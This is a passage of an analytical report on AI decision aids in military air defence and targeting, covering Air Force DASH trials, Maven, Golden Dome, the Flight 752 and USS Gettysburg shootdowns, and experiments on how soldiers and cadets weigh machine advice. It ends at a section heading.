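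None of the three trials tested a ranking of incoming threats, but DASH 1 came closest to threat evaluation. Joint Base San Antonio describes the trial's task as working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, from attack to rescue or resupply. Four companies and a military team wrote the software alongside American and Canadian battle managers. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the series, told Breaking Defense that the result was "not bad for a week's worth of coding".

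Sources differ on how many more options the machines produced than human teams in DASH 2. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports 30 times as many, with similar accuracy. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gives figures of 10 options to 3, or about three times as many. The two counts may cover different periods. Claude added that not all the machine's options were viable. One kind of mistake was proposing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

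Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, as with one company's tool, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes. Producing options quickly is therefore useful only if the software can also rank the good ones first. The Department of War says that one change to that company's algorithm would have raised validity above 90%, but this is a projection. According to DefenseScoop, the Air Force asked that the companies remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot match the scores to products.

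DASH 3 has the most striking result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives the 97% and 48% figures but not the number of plans they cover. The figures compare the best of several tools, at 97%, with typical human performance, at 48%. Picking the best performer after a trial tends to overstate how good it is, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap unless the number of plans was small.

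In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received about 20 pages of briefing documents with unclassified stand-ins for real data. The winning company had converted every spreadsheet and narrative into a form its software could use, which people may not have time to do during an attack. Organisers added the effects of weather by hand. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

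In the trials, software produced many usable plans much faster than people did on a simulated and unfamiliar problem. The published scores are only for the plans, so the trials do not show that a crew with the software defends anything better.

A May 2026 trial in the series combined several tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop afterward that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was still under way. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that a Space Force officer led a mostly Air Force crew in the next trial. The lead researcher, Elizabeth Frost, told the U.S. Air Force that the mental challenges of battle management were "domain-agnostic". That supports giving operators in different domains similar tools, but it does not establish how to weigh a threat to a satellite against a threat to a ship.

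### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines many sources of data for commanders and speeds up target selection. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five major commands.

A senior official said that the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

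Stanley also credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during the 2026 campaign against Iran. The total is evidence of scale, but Harper's report does not include how many targets were correctly identified or how many the forces would have struck without Maven. Choosing sites to attack also differs from ranking approaching threats, because there is usually more time to check a building.

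There is little independent evidence on accuracy, and it is less favourable. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of the technology in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose when the US introduced AI to its targeting there, and it found no evidence that the AI reduced that harm. The timing does not prove that the software caused the rise, and the early tools were much simpler than the 2026 system.

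It is also unclear how much Maven relies on language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which compiled US contracts, found that some projects explicitly used them, such as Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model for planning and analysis, but could only infer that Maven did.

### Golden Dome and the request for threat-sorting AI

Golden Dome is a planned system of sensors and weapons to protect the United States from missiles. Its first large tests focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in New Mexico in June 2026. The general in charge called the tests very promising but gave few details, and the Pentagon has not published the design. A group of nine companies is helping to develop the command network. In August, further tests still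 depended on money that Congress had not approved.

Public statements about AI in Golden Dome mostly describe what it will do, and none of those cited here is a test result. Pentagon slides in Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) listed AI's tasks as connecting existing sensors and interceptors and speeding up detection and tracking. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI would "rapidly present options to decision-makers". Lockheed Martin's company article *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) promotes AI as a remedy for overloaded operators. The command system could eventually reach US forces abroad as well, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*. The sky there contains more foreign and civilian traffic than a homeland missile shield would normally have to sort.

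In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software to identify space and missile threats. According to the request, quoted in Peck (2026), *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, existing tools have difficulty separating objects that are close together, following emerging threats and keeping their threat models up to date. The unit wants software that combines radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports, and shows results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two.

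The software would send alerts with confidence scores to people or directly to other machines. The request covers workflows in which an analyst takes part, a person supervises, or everything is automatic. An analyst and a fully automatic system could receive the same alert, but a score reliable enough to direct the analyst's attention may be far too unreliable for launching an interceptor.

### The case for machine ranking

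The case for machine ranking is strongest in a large mixed raid, with too many objects to examine and too few interceptors to shoot at them all. Suppose that 60 objects arrive within five minutes. Twelve are dangerous and the rest are decoys, and the defenders have 12 interceptors that never miss. An officer who needs ten seconds to judge each object can examine only 30 of them.

If this officer never makes a mistake, the officer stops all of the dangerous objects among the 30 examined, which is about 6. The other 6 interceptors go to unexamined objects more or less at random, and about one in five of those is dangerous, so the officer stops 7.2 dangerous objects on average. A program that examines all 60 in seconds stops 8.4, even though it assesses each object clearly less accurately and only 70% of the objects in its top 12 are dangerous.

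The officer and the program could do better still together. If the program's top 30 included 11 of the 12 dangerous objects, the officer could spend the five minutes on those 30 and stop all 11. The officer would use the ranking to choose what to look at first, and would still decide what to shoot. The ranking's value then depends on whether people examine the list instead of accepting it. Researchers have since tested this on soldiers and cadets.

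The argument weakens under different assumptions. With only 20 objects, the officer could examine every one in time. If some of the 48 harmless objects were airliners, the program's mistakes would kill passengers as well as waste interceptors. The assumption that interceptors are scarce is realistic, since Peck reports a continuing shortage of expensive ones such as Patriot's. Raids made up almost entirely of weapons and decoys also occur, but they can happen close to civil air routes.

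### Unfamiliar conditions, deception and false confidence

A learned model can produce near-certain estimates for inputs unlike any in its training data. In the formula for p, a cue with an unusually large value pushes the estimate towards 0% or 100%. If a new missile flies at five times the highest speed in the training examples, the model may therefore rate it with near certainty. Developers can add a check that flags such unfamiliar tracks, but it has to be separate from the confidence figure, which does not identify them.

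Small drones make this a practical problem because their behaviour varies and new types appear often. *Data-Fusion-Based Algorithm for Assessing Threat Levels of Low-Altitude and Slow-Speed Small Targets* proposes an algorithm to assess them but describes commanders' experience as irreplaceable when conditions keep changing.

Enemies can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. They may try to make a dangerous object look harmless, or make cheap objects look dangerous so that defenders waste interceptors. ILLIAC was vulnerable to a simple decoy in the 1950s. Enemies may find a learned model harder to predict than a published formula, but its users will also find it harder to notice when deception has worked. Training against simulated deception helps with the tricks the developers thought of. A high score against attackers that never adapt, such as Palmas's drones, gives little idea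 of how a model would perform against an enemy who has studied it.

Confidence figures can be wrong even when the objects are familiar. Suppose that half of the tracks in a simulator are hostile and that the model is well calibrated there, so tracks it rates at 99% are hostile 99 times in 100. Because the odds there start even, the evidence on such a track multiplies them by 99. On a quiet day when one real track in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. The track is probably harmless, but the display would still show 99%, well above the 91% threshold for firing in the earlier example.

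Developers can build in a correction, but someone has to give the software the current base rate. A buyer can also check the figures separately for quiet traffic, heavy raids and jamming, since an average over all three could hide a serious fault in one. According to Peck, the Pentagon's September request sets a time limit in seconds but calls only for "significant" improvements in accuracy over existing systems.

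## Shootdowns from 2020 to 2026

The shootdowns that investigators have described since 2020 involved older automation than the learned models now in trials, but they help show where a fatal mistake can begin. Sensors may supply bad data, or a computer or a person may misclassify a track even when the data are good. The officer with authority to fire may accept the classification without checking it, and commanders may have organised the operation so that nobody was likely to catch the mistake. These faults need different remedies. For example, making operators more sceptical does little good if one fault has corrupted every source they could check.

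### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting a counterattack. Iran's civil aviation investigators wrote in their final report, of March 2021, that the crew had not realigned the system with north after the unit changed position. The bearings it displayed were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west from the airport, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

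An error of this kind rotates the whole picture around the unit. If the error is 105 degrees, an aircraft on a course of 310 degrees (north-west) appears to be on a course of 55 degrees (north-east). A formula that scores how directly a track is heading for a defended asset would also give wrong results, whatever its weights. But the rotation does not change a track's altitude, speed or distance from the unit, so the data would still have shown a climbing aircraft.

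According to the Iranian investigators, the operator reported the target by radio, but the message never reached the coordination centre. The operator received no answer, judged the aircraft to be a threat and fired, although the rules forbade firing without an order when communications failed. A second missile followed. On this account, the operator misclassified the aircraft from bad input, without any computer ranking. The operator accepted the displayed direction and broke a rule meant to catch such mistakes. The authorities had also left the airspace open to airliners while the air defences were on high alert, a failure well above the operator's level. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, objected that the Iranian report gave too little evidence for its explanations.

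### The night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown

The US Navy has published much more about USS *Gettysburg*, a cruiser with the same Aegis combat system as *Vincennes*. In December 2024 the ship was in charge of air defence for the strike group of the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The group was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. Early on 22 December, the cruiser's crew shot down one of the carrier's own F/A-18 jets, narrowly missed a second and almost fired at a third. Nobody died. The Navy released a heavily redacted report a year later.

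The carrier's jets began a planned attack on Yemen at about 17:00 on 21 December, according to Air Force Times, whose times appear to be in UTC, three hours behind local time. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, and that the strike group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones. The Houthi attack was fairly small. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, with reports of more drones in the air.

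To meet the raid, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns. When the jets later headed back to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on *Gettysburg* believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

The first jet fired on was a tanker on approach to the carrier. Its crew saw a missile leave the cruiser at 23:25 and assumed it was meant for a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

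The second missile left the cruiser 92 seconds after the first, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). It targeted a jet that had recently refueled from the tanker. The pilot accelerated and kept a hand on the ejection handle while the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser's crew were preparing to fire at a third jet when somebody aboard shouted "abort".

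It is unclear whether anyone on the cruiser tried to save the second jet. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. The jet's crew said only that the missile's motor burned out and that it then missed them. If the ship did stop the missile, someone aboard had recognised the mistake within seconds of the second launch.

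### How the crew lost sight of its own jets

Aegis crews have several ways to recognise a friendly jet, and most were impaired the night USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest press account of the faults and quotes the investigators at length.

| Source | What it should provide | Condition that night |
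| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Faulty, which the watch team did not know |
| Link 16, a radio data link | Jets' own reports of their position and identity | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
| The cruiser's main radar | Continuous tracks of returning jets | Reduced coverage while the ship's helicopter landed |
| E-2D radar aircraft | A second view, from above | Trouble with its radar |
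| The mission plan | When and how the jets would return | Poorly understood by the watch team |

Link 16 had come back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the first shot, so the long outage that evening cannot fully explain the shootdown. The investigators also listed a problem with the messages in which aircraft report their own position and identity over the link. Radar coverage had been reduced until shortly before the crew fired, which may have contributed if the crew lost the jets' tracks and then saw the jets appear as new tracks close to the ships, as a low-flying missile might.

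The IFF system was failing intermittently. It sometimes left old replies on the screen, did not display replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, or failed to match a reply to its track in the radar picture that the ships shared. Such faults are harder to notice than a complete breakdown, in which no aircraft answers and the crew soon suspects the equipment. When most friendly aircraft still show up correctly, the crew will suspect the aircraft that does not.

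Several crew members later told investigators that IFF had often failed during the deployment. But the watch changed while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the malfunction. It was therefore reasonable for them to rely on IFF, and the fault lay with whoever should have told them. Anyone who had seen the earlier failures had less excuse for relying on it. Fatigue may also have contributed, since some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours.

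The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the IFF and radar faults. The investigators took the deficient IFF and Link 16 into account when they judged the captain's decision.

### Two false beliefs

The investigators blamed the outcome partly on an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The belief that all the jets had landed was just as dangerous, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

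Suppose that five friendly jets and one missile are heading for a carrier, and that a crew has to judge one of the six tracks. Before any other evidence, the odds that it is the missile are 1 to 5, or 17%. When IFF and Link 16 are working, each fails to identify a friendly jet one time in 20, and the failures are independent. A missile never identifies itself as friendly. If the track is silent on both systems, the odds become

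1/5 × 20 × 20 = 80,

or 80 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. If both systems are down, the silence says nothing about the track, and the probability stays at 17%.

A crew that knows both systems are down but thinks all five jets have landed will also conclude that the track is almost certainly a missile, because they know of nothing else it could be. In this example, either false belief is enough to make a friendly jet look like a missile, and people on *Gettysburg* seem to have held both.

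Correct odds might not have saved the jets. If a missile hit on the carrier would be ten times as bad as losing a jet, firing is worthwhile whenever the probability that the track is a missile exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A captain with no time to check might therefore fire at 17%. But at 17% the track is probably a friendly jet, so it is well worth radioing the jets or asking the carrier how many are still airborne, a check that would seem like a waste of time at 99%.

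### Who called the jets missiles

The jets appeared as "unknown" on the cruiser's screens, and the crew in the combat information centre took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. As far as the published accounts show, the software did not label them as missiles, whereas Patriot's computer did supply that label in the Tornado shootdown of 2003. The accounts also do not describe a computer ranking that put the jets at the top of a threat list. The *Gettysburg* shootdown is therefore weak evidence about ranking algorithms, though any algorithm given the same inputs would also have lacked the friendly identifications.

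The wrong classification then seems to have spread, as the "F-14" label had on *Vincennes*. At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed blue markings, the colour for friendly forces, on a track earlier misidentified as a missile. The markings suggest that a correct identification was available somewhere in the group by then, but too late for the first jet.

According to The Washington Times, the investigators also found earlier clues, "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft to be friendly, but the newspaper does not list them. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a broader finding that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

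That finding is partial evidence of uncritical acceptance, but information held elsewhere in the strike group may not have reached the cruiser's captain. An officer on the carrier, for example, may have known that the tanker was still airborne when nobody on the cruiser did. That would be a failure of communication, which closer attention to the cruiser's screens would not have fixed.

### Whether the investigators blamed over-reliance

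*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators found people up and down the chain of command had missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Associated Press similarly reports that the investigation largely blamed poor training and excessive reliance on technology among sailors in the combat information centre.

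Both of these are journalists' paraphrases. The closest direct quotation from the investigation is about "expectation and false belief". It supports a finding that people overtrusted IFF and Link 16, but it doesn't establish that anyone followed a recommendation to fire. None of the accounts quotes the investigators diagnosing automation bias.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), instead attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that people speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary mentions neither the equipment faults nor reliance on technology. The investigators' quoted findings support both the summary's explanation, a failure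 of teamwork, and the explanation a reader might infer from the news agency's account alone, that the sailors trusted their machines too much.

The error also differs from those in the flight simulator experiments, where students ignored gauges they knew to be accurate. A member of the *Gettysburg* watch who doubted the "unknown" label would have turned to IFF, Link 16 or the radar aircraft, and all three had problems. Most of the remaining checks relied on people, such as a call to the jets or the carrier, and communication between the ships was poor.

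### Almost five minutes without an order

Soon after the first shot, someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread through the strike group's staff that this might be friendly fire. But the battle watch captain, the staff's duty officer, did not order a ceasefire or cancel the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report of it, according to Air Force Times.

The crew launched the second missile a minute and a half after the first. An order in the first minute could have stopped that launch, but one after almost five minutes could protect only aircraft the crew had not yet fired at. The investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stepped in before the second shot.

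An order might still have failed to get through. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, that people were confused about what the cruiser was shooting at, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. The shout of "abort" did work, unlike the call on *Vincennes* that the track might be an airliner. The two cases are too different to show what makes a warning effective, though an instruction to abort is harder to ignore than a remark about what an aircraft might be.

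Bad identification data explains the first shot better than the second. By the second launch, the crew of the targeted jet had seen the first missile explode, and people outside the cruiser were beginning to realise what had happened. There were about 90 seconds to get that information to the person who could stop the firing.

### The captain, the strike group and the fleet

The investigators held the captain responsible. They wrote that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that some of the earlier decisions constraining him were outside his control. They believed that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

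Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ report that the Navy relieved him. The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not say whether he was fired for cause. Navy officials said they had taken action against those involved but declined to give details.

The case against his superiors rests largely on how little the cruiser had worked with the rest of the group. *Gettysburg* spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. A planned ten-day exercise for the whole group was cut to two days because of a shortage of fuel supply ships. One official on the group's staff said they had never had a chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

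The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence but took no part in planning the attack on Yemen. The carrier's air wing prepared an air defence briefing, but it did not go to every unit involved and the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. As a result, the cruiser's watch crew did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. If they had known the return plan, they might have questioned the missile label even without IFF.

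Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he approved the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and its crews' proficiency. Each problem may have seemed tolerable alone. Reliable IFF or a crew that knows the flight plan well can make up for the lack of the other, but *Gettysburg* had neither.

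A Navy officer told reporters, including one from TWZ, that the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Replacing one captain therefore could not remove the danger. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, but only one is publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet there, which suggests that the problem alone was not enough to cause a shootdown.

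By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. That figure covers Aegis faults in general, so the IFF repair alone may have cost much less. Officials said repairs across the fleet were still under way. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. It has released no test results showing whether a crew with repaired software and the new training is less likely to make the same mistake.

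### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The next known loss of US fighters to friendly fire in the Middle East came on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran. Three F-15E jets were shot down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries, and said the cause was under investigation.

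A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, and that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. A former US Air Force fighter pilot thought the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. That would fit an attack by another fighter, but the pilot was not part of the investigation and was inferring this from the crews' survival.

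If a fighter pilot did fire, the pilot may have been able to see the targets, unlike anyone in the cruiser's combat information centre. The former pilot said the usual procedure is to send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, identify the aircraft visually. Even a jet with its IFF off should not be attacked unless it shows hostile intent, the former pilot added. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF on.

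The former pilot also said that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. But Kuwaiti forces had reason to be tense, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. A pilot expecting Iranian aircraft might misread what was in plain view, much as some of the *Vincennes* crew misread a climbing airliner.

The input may have been bad if the F-15Es were not sending IFF replies. Someone certainly misclassified the jets, but it is not known whether the pilot did so alone or accepted a label from a ground controller or a computer. Command may also have failed, for instance by not telling the Kuwaiti pilots where American jets would be flying. Neither CENTCOM nor the magazine's sources mentioned a threat-ranking system, so the incident is not evidence of automation bias.

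## Experiments on soldiers and cadets, 2022 to 2026

Investigators of a shootdown can seldom find out what the crew would have decided without the computer, but experimenters can get much closer by giving many people the same task and controlling when the advice is wrong. Most of the early laboratory studies used students or pilots. From 2022, researchers gave military tasks to the general public and then to cadets and soldiers, who resisted or ignored machine advice more than many experts had expected. But these experiments left out several conditions that encourage people to defer to a machine.

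### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn ran their aircraft-identification experiment in 2022 in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. On average they were right 53% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

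In the next ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. After most answers, a message gave advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants could change their answer. The message described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Whether the advice was correct was random, so even the algorithm described as extensively tested was wrong about half the time.

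People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. To see who switched, Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, familiarity with AI, and experience with programming and AI products. In their statistical model, a person who scored 0 had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

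The evidence that switching falls at high levels of background comes from very few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, nobody scored above 0.9, and only 25 of 9,016 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The published coefficients give 16% only for a perfect score of 1, and about 19% for the highest score anyone reached. They also put the peak at 0.42, but the raw averages peak near the average score of 0.22. The data support a rise in switching at low levels of background better than they support the return to caution among experts.

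The switching measure also counts changes from wrong answers to right ones the same as the reverse, so more switching does not necessarily mean more errors. The peak could mean that people who know a little about AI are the most open to advice, good or bad. Another analysis comes closer to measuring judgement, which matters more than how often people took advice. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests knowing more about AI helped them tell good advice from bad.

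### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. For comparison they took the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice:

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
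| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% is 20 errors divided by all 516 rounds, including those in which the advice was correct. If half the rounds had wrong advice, the cadets followed it in 20 of about 258, or 8%, and the civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18%. The adjusted rates come from a regression on the wrong-advice rounds alone, which also controls for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. The adjusted rate of 8.3%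 is more useful than the 3.9% for estimating how often a cadet will follow a bad recommendation.

The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched to it. A cadet who was right at first, received matching advice and kept the same answer was not counted as following it. The researchers say they looked for rounds in which the advice differed from the first answer, but their totals seem to include rounds in which it matched. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and 44% of those is 519, almost exactly the 516 in the table. If about 258 of these had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down good advice 89% of the time. It is much more likely that in most of those 229 cases the cadet's first answer was already correct.

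The rates can be roughly corrected by assuming that first answers were as accurate as answers in the practice rounds, which were right 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for civilians. On that assumption, cadets started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds and refused correction in about 30 of those, or half. Civilians started with a wrong answer in about 380 rounds and refused correction in about 300, or four-fifths. These estimates are uncertain because the real rounds had a time limit and the number with correct advice is itself an estimate. Even so, the near-identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% do not establish that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI. The paper's finding that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups has the same weakness.

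Refusing good advice may also be sensible at the time. When a cadet who is right 77% of the time disagrees with an aid that is right 50% of the time, the aid is right in only 23% of the disagreements. If the aid is right 90% of the time, that rises to

0.9 × 0.23 / (0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 0.77) = 73%,

and the cadet should switch. Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was, and in fact it was no better than a coin. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer out of confidence in themselves, without distrusting the machine.

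### Why the cadets did better

The cadets' most obvious advantage was that they could do the task. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has much more reason to ignore the AI than someone who guessed. Many civilians may have switched because they did not know the answer, rather than because they trusted the AI over the evidence.

The regression adjusts for scores from five practice rounds, which are too few to measure skill well. A person who is right 77% of the time will get three or fewer of the five right about a third of the time, and someone who only guesses will get four or more right about a fifth of the time. The adjusted rates therefore probably still reflect some of the difference in skill.

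Because the cadets were more skilled, they also started with the right answer more often and so had more opportunities to switch to a wrong one. Based on the practice figures, cadets abandoned a correct answer in about 10% of these opportunities and civilians in about 35%. The gap between the groups is therefore real and may be larger than the published rates suggest, though its cause is less clear.

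Kahn and colleagues point to the cadets' education, which includes lessons on AI. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as civilians on AI knowledge, but neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted errors in the regression. The earlier curve does not clearly support the explanation either. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, close to the fitted peak, where people should switch most. (The two studies weighted the index differently, so the comparison is loose.)

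The cadets' responses to the description of the adviser are better evidence of calibrated trust. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing, and hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. The matched civilians switched about equally often under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, without explaining the difference. Cadets also tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians tended to agree. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help here because the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often.

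Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart. ChatGPT appeared after the civilians had answered, so they had seen much less of AI than young adults had by 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on the year and that most people's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is a sound defence of the accuracy comparison, but people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice could well have changed. Surveying a new sample of civilians in 2025 would have settled whether it had.

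The cadets were also volunteers (236 of the 529 invited). Most were male, while most of the civilians were female, and many civilians came from countries other than the United States. West Point selects its students, so the difference may have existed before they arrived. The experiment did not compare cadets before and after training, so it does not fully support the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

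The experiment measured only commission errors. When no advice arrived, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not detect omission errors.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a more realistic tool and a much larger military sample. Its researchers recreated the interface and functions of a real AI system for recommending targets and tested this replica in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project's outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, participants judged intelligence about a target that came from either AI or human analysts, to test whether they would defer more to the AI.

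In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the study's abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, explanations also led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

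This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a computer's recommendation to a colleague's. But comparing two sources shows only which one people trust more. Suppose participants approve 90% of the strikes recommended by analysts and 80% of those recommended by AI, when only 60% of the targets are genuine. They trust the AI less than the analysts, but they trust both too much. To detect over-reliance, an experimenter has to include recommendations that participants could recognise as wrong.

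The effect of collateral damage could also arise without any dislike of machines. Suppose an officer thinks a target is genuine with a probability of 93% if an analyst identified it and 89% if the AI did. If a wrong strike is twice as bad as a missed one, the officer should approve any target above 67%, which includes both. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 91%, and the officer should approve only the analyst's target. A small difference in estimated accuracy then produces a large difference in approvals. Whether that difference counts as aversion depends on whether the AI is in fact less accurate.

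More explanation may raise approval of recommendations without helping people judge which ones to approve. Raising approval of the AI's recommendations to the level of the analysts' is an improvement only if the AI's deserved as much trust. Earlier research, mostly on civilians, found that explanations often made people accept advice without making their decisions more accurate.

### Australian trainees and labels on a screen

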